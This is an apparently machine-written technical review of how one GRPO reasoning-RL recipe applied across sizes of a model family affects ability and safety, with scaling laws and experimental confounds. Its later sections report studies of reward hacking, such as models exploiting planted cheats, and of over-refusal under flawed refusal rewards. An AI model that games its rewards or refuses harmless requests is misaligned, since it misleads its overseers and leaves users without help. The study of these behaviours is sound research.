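# Applying one reasoning reinforcement-learning recipe to several sizes of a model family: separating the effects of size and training on safety

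## Reasoning training, model families and the factorial design

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, sometimes running to thousands of words, before answering. Developers make one by training an ordinary language model further with reinforcement learning (RL). The model produces attempts, a scoring rule rates them, and the training program adjusts the model to make highly rated attempts more likely. In reasoning RL, the score depends on whether the final answer passes a check, such as matching the known solution to a maths problem.

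Researchers want to know how reasoning training affects a model's safety, and whether the effect differs between small and large models. Size means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network; a "7B" model has seven billion. Tests on finished models give no clear answer even about size alone. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) point out in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* that larger models are harder to provoke into harmful output after safety training, but also more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Finished models of different sizes also usually differ in many ways besides size.

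Researchers usually separate the effects of size and training with a size ladder. They train several sizes of one model family with the same recipe (algorithm, data, reward, number of steps and settings) and run the same safety tests on each model before and after training.

### What each stage of training does

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text and picks up grammar, facts and a fair amount of problem-solving ability. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no settled habit of answering or refusing questions.

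Instruction tuning trains a model to answer requests. Developers collect requests with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Many then add training on people's preferences between responses. Safety training uses the same methods to teach the model to refuse to help with a bomb but still help with chemistry homework. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek gathered 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe and used them to train a reward model, a second network that scores responses. Those scores formed part of the reward in the last round of RL for DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1.

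Reasoning RL has a narrower aim. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying it directly to the V3 base model, without instruction tuning first. The model was rewarded for a correct final answer and for marking off its reasoning with tags. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American maths competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward did not depend on how long or how harmful a response was, but responses grew longer during training.

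DeepSeek's scores for the intermediate versions of R1 show that a training stage can improve one ability while barely changing another. After fine-tuning on a few thousand conversational examples, the model scored 71.7 on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, and 59.0 on the AIME math exam. Reasoning RL then raised the AIME score to 74.0 but left the IFEval score almost unchanged at 72.0. These scores come from a single model with 671 billion parameters, and they measure ability rather than safety. The ladder experiments can test whether reasoning RL also leaves a model's refusals unchanged, and whether this holds at every size.

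### How GRPO works

These experiments usually use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a variant of an older method, PPO, that uses less memory. PPO trains an extra network to estimate how well an answer is likely to score, while GRPO omits that network and compares the model's answers with one another. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO keeps two copies of the model's weights in memory, compared with three for PPO.

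For each question the model writes a group of answers, 64 of them in the DeepSeekMath run and 16 in the R1 runs. A rule scores each answer, typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The algorithm then converts the score r_i of each answer into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. A problem that a 0.5B model never solves and a 7B model solves half the time therefore trains only the 7B model, so two model sizes can work through the same dataset and receive rather different training.

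Next comes the update. Every token carries the advantage of the answer it belongs to, and the algorithm makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less so. Write ρ for a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. GRPO maximises the following quantity, averaged over the answers and their tokens:

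min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ) − β·D

The clip function keeps ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, raising the probability of a token in a good answer adds nothing more to the objective once it reaches 1.2 times its previous value. This limits how much one lucky batch can change the model. D measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference copy, usually the model at the start of training, and β sets the size of the penalty for that drift.

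The drift penalty deserves more attention for its effect on safety than it gets. A reward for correct maths answers has no bearing on refusals, so the penalty is the only part of the objective that pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour. Two experiments described as GRPO can differ fortyfold in the penalty's coefficient, β, which was 0.04 in DeepSeekMath and 0.001 in the R1 runs. The R1 team also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, which gradually loosens the tie to the original.

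GRPO's original formula divides by the number of tokens in each answer, so the penalty per token for a wrong answer is smaller when the answer is longer. *OR Else* (2026), which proposes a replacement for the clipping step, cites earlier work that found a bias towards longer responses in GRPO's objective. Some of the growth in thinking length during RL may therefore be a by-product of the algorithm.

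### The Qwen2.5 family, and the trouble with finished models

A model family is a set of models that one developer builds at several sizes, with a common design and mostly the same training data. The standard example is Qwen2.5, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2024 at 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B parameters. Each size comes in a base version, which has only been pretrained, and an instruct version, which has also had instruction tuning and safety training. Anyone can download the weights and train them further. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) applied one GRPO recipe to all seven sizes in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. The Qwen team had already used GRPO to make the instruct versions, so an experiment that starts from them compares models that have had some RL with models that have had more.

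Newer generations can be less convenient because they offer fewer sizes to compare. Qwen released the open weights of Qwen3.8 in August 2026 in two sizes, 27B and 2.4 trillion parameters. That is probably one reason why so much of the evidence still comes from a 2024 model family.

Comparing finished reasoning models does not reliably separate the effects of size and training, because developers often train the sizes of a family differently. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the flagship models of that family went through four stages of further training, including reinforcement learning (RL) with GRPO on 3,995 checkable problems. The team instead used distillation for the 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B models, training them to imitate the larger ones with about a tenth of the processor hours. A safety gap between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B could therefore come from their size or from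 their different training.

Differences in training can easily affect scores far more than differences in size. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists AIME 2025 scores for several Qwen3 models in their non-thinking versions. The original 4B model scored 19.1. The 8B model scored 20.9, less than two points higher, while a later release of the 4B model scored 47.4, about 28 points higher than the original.

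R1-Zero's reasoning grew longer as its training went on, so comparing a model before and after RL mixes the effect of changes to the weights with the effect of more thinking. Qwen3 partly addresses this with a thinking budget. When the reasoning reaches a length set by the user, the software cuts it off and inserts an instruction to answer immediately. Experimenters can use such a cap to vary thinking length while keeping the weights the same. Without that kind of control, a large finished model differs from a small one in parameter count, RL, thinking length and possibly data, and more testing of the same finished models will not separate the effects of these differences.

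### What the experiments measure

Safety is too broad a word to put in a table, and the experiments use narrower outcomes.

- Harmful compliance is the share of dangerous or abusive requests that a model goes along with.
- Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model turns down, often because they resemble harmful ones.
- Reward hacking means earning the training reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, as when a model writes code that recognises the tests and prints the expected results.
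- Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of the truth or of their own interests.
- Readability of the reasoning is how well a person or a monitoring program can follow the written steps, which R1-Zero made harder by mixing English and Chinese in one chain of thought.

A model that refused everything would have a perfect score on harmful compliance, so that figure means little without over-refusal beside it.

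### Main effects and interactions

A factorial design tests every combination of its factors. Two model sizes, each tested before and after RL, give four cells. The numbers below are invented measures of harmful compliance.

| | Before RL | After RL | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 10% | 30% | +20 | +1.35 |
| 32B | 5% | 12% | +7 | +0.95 |

The main effect of a factor is its average effect across the levels of the other factor. Training raises harmful compliance by 20 points at 7B and by 7 at 32B, so its main effect is +13.5 points. Harmful compliance is 5 points lower at 32B than at 7B before training and 18 points lower after, so the main effect of size is −11.5 points. The interaction is the effect of training at 32B minus its effect at 7B, which is 7 − 20 = −13 points, so training appears to affect the larger model much less when measured in points.

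The last column uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1−p), where p is the probability of an event. Statisticians often prefer this scale for percentages because it accounts for where a model starts. Going from 1% to 2% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 67%, since both roughly double the odds. In log-odds the interaction is 0.95 minus 1.35, or about −0.4, so the larger model's advantage is less than a third of the effect at 7B, rather than two-thirds.

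The choice of scale may also determine whether the interaction is distinguishable from noise. If each of the four percentages came from 200 separate prompts, the interaction would lie 2.7 standard errors from zero in percentage points but only 0.8 in log-odds. Most researchers would report the first result as a finding but not the second, although both come from the same 800 responses. If the 32B model had ended at 20% instead of 12%, the interaction would also have opposite signs on the two scales, at −5 percentage points and +0.2 in log-odds.

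I would not call either scale wrong, and they suit different questions.

Percentage points count the extra harmful answers per hundred requests, which is what someone running a service cares about. Log-odds are better for judging whether training affected two models equally strongly when their starting rates differ. Anyone who claims that large models withstand training better should state the scale on which the claim holds.

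Measuring the effect of training at each model size requires results from before training, which are easy to neglect. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes them for four Qwen2.5 sizes from 1.5B to 14B, on small grid games in which a visible score and a hidden safety score can diverge. All four sizes performed near the floor before RL, over five repeats each. This supports the paper's claim that RL on the visible score caused the later gap between the two scores.

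### What a ladder holds constant

In these experiments, "size" means both parameter count and pretraining computation. Pretraining computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so on identical text a 72B model takes over 140 times as much as a 0.5B model. No model family of this kind can separate the two, so Tan and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that the shared architecture of Qwen2.5 leaves parameter count as the only variable.

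Models in the same family may also differ in their pretraining text. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), on the generation before Qwen2.5, reports that the 0.5B model was trained on 12 trillion tokens and the other dense models (those that use all their parameters on every token) on a more strictly filtered dataset of about 7 trillion. Such differences can affect safety. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), two copies of one model received different text at the end of pretraining, web pages for one and safety-related material for the other. Both then went through the same fine-tuning and the same GRPO on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The copy trained on safety material lost far less of its tendency to refuse, and it lost less than the other copy in each of three repeats.

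Models of different sizes also start from different behaviour, and RL can only reinforce what a model already produces at least occasionally. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a maths experiment in which a version of a 7B Qwen2.5 model that showed the target behaviour 3.9% of the time learned it from dense rewards (frequent or graded feedback) but not from sparse ones. A version that started at 26.6% learned it from both. A version of the 1.5B Qwen2 model that started at 0.3% failed under either reward. The same recipe can therefore work at one size and do almost nothing at another, and a model that the training did not change will look reassuringly stable in a safety test.

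The same training settings may not suit every model size. For pretraining, the Qwen3 team predicted the best learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and batch size separately for each model. Tan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 for every model from 0.5B to 72B. Tuning the settings for each size would suit the individual models better, but they would no longer be trained with the same recipe.

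## What the same training does to the abilities of models of different sizes

To judge whether a model's safety remained intact after reasoning RL, an experimenter has to know how much the model learned, which is easiest to see in tests of its abilities.

### The Qwen2.5 ladder

Tan and colleagues presented their work at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. They trained 63 models on about 50,000 maths problems, using base and instruct versions of all seven Qwen2.5 sizes and running each configuration three times. Every run used GRPO with the same learning rate, batches of 512, answers of at most 4,096 tokens and a drift penalty (β) of 0.001. They measured test loss, the share of 500 held-out problems that a model got wrong, but did not measure safety.

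Tan and colleagues summarise the results in two formulas:

log L(N, X) = −k(N) · log X + E(N)

k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

L is the test loss and N is the number of parameters. X is the amount of a resource used in training, either arithmetic operations or training problems. For each model size, E(N) sets the height of the curve and k(N) sets its steepness, so multiplying X by 10 multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −k(N). Kmax is the steepness that very large models would approach, and N0 is the model size at which the steepness is half of Kmax.

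For compute, the fit to the base models up to 32B gave a Kmax of 0.152 and an N0 of 17.4 billion parameters. The last two columns below are calculated from those values. Their 72B entries are predictions, and the 72B model's actual curve was close to them.

| Size | Accuracy after RL, base | Accuracy after RL, instruct | k(N), base | Fall in errors per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 7.0% | 7.8% | 0.004 | 1% |
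| 1.5B | 11.6% | 13.8% | 0.012 | 3% |
| 3B | 18.2% | 21.6% | 0.022 | 5% |
| 7B | 33.8% | 38.0% | 0.044 | 10% |
| 14B | 45.0% | 48.8% | 0.068 | 14% |
| 32B | 54.0% | 59.0% | 0.098 | 20% |
| 72B | 60.7% | 61.7% | 0.122 | 25% |

RL training hardly changes the smallest model, so any safety test on it afterward is close to a test of the original model.

Among the largest models, the steepness still rises with size, but more slowly. It grows by 45% from 14B to 32B and by 24% from 32B to 72B, although both steps multiply the size by about 2.3. Tan and colleagues call this saturation beyond 32B. The data show the slowdown, but the maximum steepness is much less certain. Their Qwen2.5 fits put N0 between 11.5 and 28.3 billion parameters, although each fit explains more than 99% of the variance. Those values imply that the 72B model has between 72% and 86% of the maximum steepness, and Qwen2.5 has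 no larger model to check this against.

At equal compute, the 32B model was ahead of the 72B model early on but fell behind later, so stopping the comparison early would have made 32B look like the better size. Tan and colleagues count 6NT operations for a model with N parameters that trains on T tokens, so with the same compute the 32B model can train on 2.25 times as many tokens. Their count has no separate term for generating the answers. Including one would, by the same arithmetic, add about a third at every size, which would shift the curves sideways without changing their slopes.

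They also tested the effect of reusing training problems. With the total amount of training fixed, going through a smaller set up to 25 times did no significant harm, but going through it 100 times caused overfitting. This helps anyone who wants to train several model sizes but has few problems.

The same law fitted four Llama 3 instruct models from 1B to 70B, again explaining more than 99% of the variance. The Llama models improved more slowly, with a Kmax between 0.074 and 0.091, and the 70B model peaked at about 50% accuracy. Tan and colleagues conclude that the law comes from the optimisation process rather than the architecture. However, four sizes are weak evidence for a curve with two free parameters, and the two smaller models belong to the Llama 3.2 release while the two larger ones belong to 3.1. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), a study of a method that trains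 models on pairs of better and worse responses, also used Llama models from both releases. It did not treat them as one scaling series, because the step to 8B changes the model version as well as the size.

Most of the improvement was in mathematics. Errors fell on four other maths benchmarks, from school word problems to AIME, but scores for writing code and answering science questions hardly changed. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles, particularly those with 14B parameters.

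Side effects of this kind also depend on the model family. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both models improved at maths, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. Refusal is also a non-maths behaviour, so finding a simple law for maths accuracy gives little reason to expect one for safety.

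### Which curve fits which part of a run

Tan and colleagues' formula has no ceiling. If it held forever, enough training would bring the loss to zero and even the 0.5B model would eventually solve every problem. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

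R(C) is the share of problems solved after compute C, R0 is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises.

They tested the formula on an 8B model, which they trained for 100,000 GPU-hours with a recipe called ScaleRL. (A GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour.) A sigmoid fitted to data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. A power law with its own adjustable ceiling, fitted to the same data, predicted 1.0. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that prediction to 0.74. The power law gave the right ceiling only when it was fitted to late data alone, when a forecast is of little use.

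Other researchers use a log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives it as the straight-line approximation to a sigmoid before the curve flattens. Tan and colleagues use a slightly different law, which is a straight line in the logarithm of the loss. The two laws are hard to tell apart when the loss falls by only a modest fraction.

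Cheng and colleagues compared the log-linear law with the sigmoid by fitting both to the first 200 steps of two runs on Qwen3-14B-Base, then continuing the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over the first 200 steps the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. Afterwards the run on maths alone stayed closer to the log-linear forecast, while the run on maths and code flattened in line with the sigmoid. Forecasts were reliable for maths but noticeably worse for coding and planning.

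So the log-linear and power laws suit the middle of a run, and the sigmoid is the safer choice once improvement slows or for predicting where it will stop. Neither kind of curve fits the start of a run very well. Khatri and colleagues leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when reward climbs fast. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) describes almost the reverse, a slow start, then a rise and a plateau. It derives that shape by treating the expected reward like a weight on a damped spring, with the optimiser's momentum supplying the inertia.

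The choice of curve affects how to interpret a comparison across model sizes, because a model near its ceiling improves slowly whatever its size. Shen and colleagues saw this on easy test problems, where the slopes of their stronger models shrank as those models had less room to improve. Part of the saturation beyond 32B could have the same cause. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues offer an S-shaped alternative with a separate term for how much RL can reduce the loss at each size. That amount rises from 0.07 at 3B to 0.33 at 32B and is 0.31 at 72B. The number of training problems needed for half the improvement shows no clear trend with size. This fit suggests that large models gain more from the training but don't reach their gains any faster, though it uses only the first 30% of each run.

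It is also unclear how much of the effect of size in these laws comes from size itself. Shen and colleagues trained small language models on chess, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, and varied size and pretraining separately. Each model learned from human games, practised on written-out lines of play, and then trained with GRPO on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the rate of improvement under RL depended more on the number of pretraining tokens than on the number of parameters. For a fixed number of tokens, larger models improved only slightly faster.

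A check with a 1B model trained on mathematical text showed the same dependence on pretraining tokens. Chess models are very different from Qwen2.5, but the result is a reason not to attribute every difference between model sizes to parameter count.

ScaleRL is weak evidence about the effect of size because the models it compares differ in at least three ways. The larger model, Llama-4 Scout, passed the 8B model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute and had a much higher performance ceiling. But Scout is also a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, and it comes from a newer generation.

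### When every answer in a group gets the same score

Identical settings do not give every model the same amount of usable training, because a model learns nothing from a GRPO group with identical scores. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward's gradient, the direction in which the program would adjust the weights, is zero for such a group, and notes that any drift penalty still acts. Tan and colleagues used such a penalty, so in their runs a uniform group could only pull a model back towards the reference copy.

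A group with both right and wrong answers produces a gradient whose strength depends on how many are right. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that if k of G answers are right, the update is scaled by √(k(G − k))/G. For eight answers, that factor is 0.5 when four are right and 0.33 when only one is.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) works out how often uniform groups occur. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

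P(no gradient) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate on the problem | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | practically 0 |

With eight answers per group, more than half the groups are uniform once the pass rate drops below about 8%. The 0.5B base model in Tan and colleagues' series ended training with a pass rate of 7.0%. The published settings do not give the group size, but if it was eight, at least 56% of this model's groups would have carried no gradient from the reward even at the end of training. The corresponding minimum for the 72B model is 2%. Both true figures are probably higher, because pass rates differ between problems, and any variation around the same average makes uniform groups more common.

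Changing the prompt can have the same effect as changing the model. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested a 1B model on school maths problems. With an instruction alone, the model usually produced the right answer tags but solved only 0.08% of the problems. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight answers would have been all wrong, and a 200-step run would have used 6,400 groups to obtain about 40 useful ones. With the same weights, adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the pass rate to 18.3% and made 80% of groups useful for training. A researcher who used the first prompt for every model size could easily mistake a problem with the prompt's format for an effect of size.

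Tan and colleagues sorted their training problems from easy to hard by the pass rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That order suits a 7B model, but a 0.5B model is likely to fail almost all the later problems, and a 72B model can probably already solve most of the early ones. The order also complicates comparisons at equal compute, because the smaller model gets further down the list and trains on harder problems.

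Some recipes adjust the training data to the model's performance. ScaleRL drops from each batch any group of attempts that all received the same reward, and it permanently removes a problem once the model solves it in at least 90% of attempts. Both changes raised the performance ceiling. Applied to several model sizes, the same rules would give each size a different set of problems.

### What "the same recipe" can mean

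Researchers use the phrase for at least five kinds of comparison, and each leaves something different between the sizes.

| Held equal | Still different between sizes |
|---|---|
| Settings | How well the settings suit each model |
| Effort spent on tuning | The settings themselves |
| Training steps | Compute, by a factor of 144 between 0.5B and 72B for the same number of tokens |
| Compute | The number of steps and of problems seen |
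| Reward reached | Steps, compute and how far the weights had to move |

Tan and colleagues' runs, with equal settings throughout, allow comparisons at equal data or equal compute, depending on which axis one reads.

Equal tuning means running the same search for every model and keeping the best result for each. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) did this with five learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.00005. The best learning rate can change with model size. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, it was 0.000002 for the 1B Llama model and 0.000004 for the 3B model. That study covers preference training, so the numbers may not apply to GRPO. It also found that, at every Llama size, the best learning rate differed between two ways of combining its benchmarks. A learning rate chosen for maths accuracy is therefore not necessarily the fair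 choice for a safety comparison.

The settings also depend on one another. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trained a 30B Qwen3 model with GRPO and doubled the batch from 128 prompts to 256. With the learning rate unchanged, the model learned more slowly from the same number of responses. Multiplying the learning rate by √2, the square root of the batch increase, brought the learning curve back in line with the smaller batch's. This matters for ladders because uniform groups carry no gradient, so a model with mostly uniform groups is in effect training on a much smaller batch. Two models with the same nominal batch of 512 may therefore need different learning rates.

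The best settings also change with compute. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained game-playing agents with seven learning rates, seven batch sizes and four model sizes at each of seven compute budgets. The best batch size grew by a factor of about 1.8 in one game and 2.5 in the other with each tenfold increase in compute, while the best learning rate barely changed. These agents were not language models and did not use GRPO, but a single batch size is still unlikely to be best for every budget in a ladder. Even a perfectly tuned GRPO ladder would not establish what happens with other algorithms, because the ranking of algorithms can change with model size.

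The best comparison depends on the question. A developer who plans to run an existing training job on a larger model would compare models trained with the same settings for the same number of steps. One with a fixed budget would compare them at equal compute. Equal reward is the natural choice for testing whether a large model loses less safety than a small one in reaching the same skill, because otherwise the model that learned more has also had more opportunity to change.

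Equal reward is harder to arrange than equal steps or equal compute. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the 0.5B base model finished at 7.0% and the 7B model at 33.8%, so there may be no accuracy that both pass through during training. Matching models by their gain in accuracy avoids this problem, but a five-point gain from 2% is hardly comparable to one from 50%. The practical solution is to save each model at many points during training and run the safety tests on every saved version. The experimenter can then compare the sizes at equal steps, compute or reward, and check whether the conclusion holds in each case.

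### Starting models that have already had RL

All these comparisons assume that the models start from the same point. An instruct model that has already been through RL does not give a clean "before" measurement. Wu and Tang (2026) avoided this problem in their study of reward hacking, *From Rebound to Remedy*, by using Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, both from late 2024. They describe these models as from the last generation before RL with automatically checked answers became standard in post-training. In a newer model, previous RL could have hidden the behaviour they wanted to observe or interacted with it.

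Earlier RL is a confound because it changes both a model's starting point and how much the model gains from further RL. If a model has already had as much RL compute as the experiment will add, on similar tasks, the experiment doubles the total. Under the log-linear law, this produces 30% of the gain that a tenfold increase would. For a model with a tenth of that earlier training, the same experiment would increase the total elevenfold and produce about three and a half times as much gain as in the first model. If the developer gave the larger sizes more RL than the smaller ones, an experimenter could easily mistake the effect of this earlier training for an effect of size.

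Safety results are open to the same error. If refusals hardly change during an experiment, reasoning RL may not affect them, or earlier RL may already have done the damage. A reward hack that appears within ten steps may be new, or the model may have learned it during the developer's own training. Repeating the experiment with another seed can't separate these explanations, because every run starts from a model with the same training history.

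Starting from base models avoids most of the problem, and Tan and colleagues' results suggest that the choice between base and instruct models matters little for maths. After training, their instruct models scored higher than the base models by 0.8 points at 0.5B, 5 points at 32B and 1 point at 72B, and the same law fitted both. The choice matters much more for safety, because a base model has little refusal behaviour for the training to erode.

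The cleaner option is to build the starting models and give every size the same supervised training before any RL. Shen and colleagues did this for their chess models, but it limited them to 1 billion parameters. Some differences in training history remain, and *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews evidence that the same RL objective can produce different outcomes depending on what pretraining has made available.

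*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* links too much supervised training to a loss of variety in a model's answers during later RL. At the worst point, 85% of groups carried no gradient. A model size that memorises the supervised examples faster than the others could therefore enter RL with less left to learn from, even though every model had seen the same data.

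## The view that larger models are less easily spoiled by flawed rewards

A program can check a maths answer against the known solution, but few other tasks have such a reliable reward. Developers who want good medical advice or sensible refusals have to reward something easier to measure, such as certain words or another model's approval, and a model can score well on these measures without doing the task well. On one view, flawed rewards harm large models less because these models can more often earn the reward by doing the task, and so gain less from shortcuts.

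GRPO's formula gives the argument some support. Suppose a model writes eight answers and one earns the reward through a shortcut. If the other seven fail, the shortcut answer has an advantage of +2.65. If six of the other seven earn it without the shortcut, every rewarded answer has an advantage of +0.38, so the push towards the shortcut is a seventh as strong.

There is also evidence that models take shortcuts more often when the task is hard. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted detectable ways to cheat in text-based games, such as a hidden file containing the solution. They then made the games harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Cheating rose with difficulty in most of the games and for most of the five models.

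*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) instead varied the difficulty of the shortcut, by adding hints to the maths problems used to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model earned almost the full reward within a few steps when the hint was direct, and took longer when it had to work the hint out. Every version ended close to the maximum reward, so a harder shortcut delayed the hacking but did not prevent it.

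*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, with visible tests of single features and hidden tests that used the features together. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker ones failed more of the hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues count the gap between a model's visible and hidden test results as reward hacking. However, a model that wasn't exploiting the tests but couldn't get the features to work together would show the same gap.

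None of these experiments trained several sizes of one family with the same recipe.

### Safe and risky questions about images

The best evidence for the view comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-VL-Instruct, a model family that accepts both images and text, at 2B, 4B, 8B and 32B. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The researchers first trained each model to imitate 2,439 example responses, then applied GRPO on 649 prompts. Responses were at most 256 tokens long, so the results may not carry over to models that reason at length.

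The outcome-only reward depends mainly on the prompt's risk label and on whether the response contains a refusal phrase. On a risky prompt, refusing earns +3 and answering earns −3. On a harmless prompt, refusing earns −1.5 and answering earns +1.5. If p is the probability that a prompt is risky, the expected reward is 3p − 1.5(1 − p) for refusing and the negative of that for answering. Refusing therefore has the higher expected reward whenever p is above one third.

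In the training set, 36% of the prompts were risky. A model would earn the most reward by treating each prompt correctly, but if it couldn't tell risky prompts from harmless ones, it would earn more by refusing everything than by answering everything. If larger models are better at recognising risk, they have less reason to refuse harmless questions, as the view predicts.

The answer-aware reward gives less weight to the decision to refuse and adds 3√c, where c is the share of a reference answer's words that appear in the response. A response containing a quarter of those words earns an extra 1.5.

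Yao and colleagues had a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judge the responses to 320 test prompts. They report four measures.

- The hacking rate is the share of responses after RL that the judge classifies as reward hacking.
- The worse rate is the share of prompts for which the judge scores the response after RL below the one before it.
- The reward-oracle gap is the average change in that score, which runs from 0 to 10.
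- The newly rewarded failure rate is the hacking rate among prompts for which RL raised the training reward.

| Size | Hacking rate, outcome-only | Hacking rate, answer-aware | Worse rate, answer-aware | Reward-oracle gap, answer-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40.0% | +0.21 |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 35.3% | +0.48 |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 41.7% | +0.01 |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 26.4% | +0.22 |

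Hacking fell as model size increased under both rewards. Under the outcome-only reward, nearly all of the drop came between 2B and 8B, and the difference between 8B and 32B was about three of the 320 prompts. Adding a keyword-based check for objects in the image to the answer-aware reward raised the hacking rate again, by 2.2 to 3.4 points at every size.

The comparisons with the model before RL are less encouraging. Under the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the 32B model's responses were worse than before RL. The reward-oracle gap was −0.98 at 2B and −0.64 at 32B. The average loss of quality therefore shrank by only about a third, while the hacking rate fell by more than half. With the answer-aware reward, average quality improved at every size, but the gains showed no trend with size.

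The outcome-only reward's length penalty may explain why so many responses got worse at 32B. The reward has no term for the quality of an answer, but it subtracts 0.01 per word. Suppose a model answers a harmless question eight times, with four answers of 50 words and four of 100. The rewards differ by only 0.5, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the short answers get an advantage of +1 and the long ones get −1. These are the same advantages that four right and four wrong answers would get. Once a large model makes the right decision every time, the training therefore mostly teaches it to write shorter answers.

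It is also unclear how much of the difference in hacking comes from RL, because Yao and colleagues give no hacking rates for the models before RL. The small models may already have refused too often. Yao and colleagues argue that RL created new failures, because the newly rewarded failure rate exceeded the overall hacking rate at both 2B and 32B under both rewards. But that measure doesn't require the earlier response to have been acceptable, so it can count an old failure as a new one.

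Most of this hacking is probably over-refusal. The judge's instructions list five signs of hacking, including unnecessary refusals, short stock refusals and answers too cautious to be useful. Helping with a dangerous request is not on the list, and 239 of the 320 test prompts are harmless. The falling hacking rate is therefore evidence that larger models stay more useful under this reward, but it is very little evidence about whether they are less likely to comply with harmful requests.

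Yao and colleagues report no repeated runs, and they list 4-bit compression during the imitation stage only for the 2B model. Small differences between sizes can easily reverse with more runs. In a comparison of Qwen3 models trained on very noisy rewards, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) first reported scores of 0.804 for the 4B model and 0.769 for the 8B, but a larger set of runs raised the 8B average to about 0.817. The fall from 42.6% to 19.1% is too large to be due to the chance selection of test prompts, but the later differences could be.

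### How the trend changes with the algorithm

All the results above come from GRPO. Yao and colleagues also compared three algorithms at 2B, 4B and 8B, using a reward designed to be easy to exploit. One exact refusal sentence earned +5, other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned +1, and everything else earned −1. The reward did not depend on whether the prompt was risky.

The two alternatives to GRPO are RLOO and DAPO. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that can set different upper and lower clipping limits.

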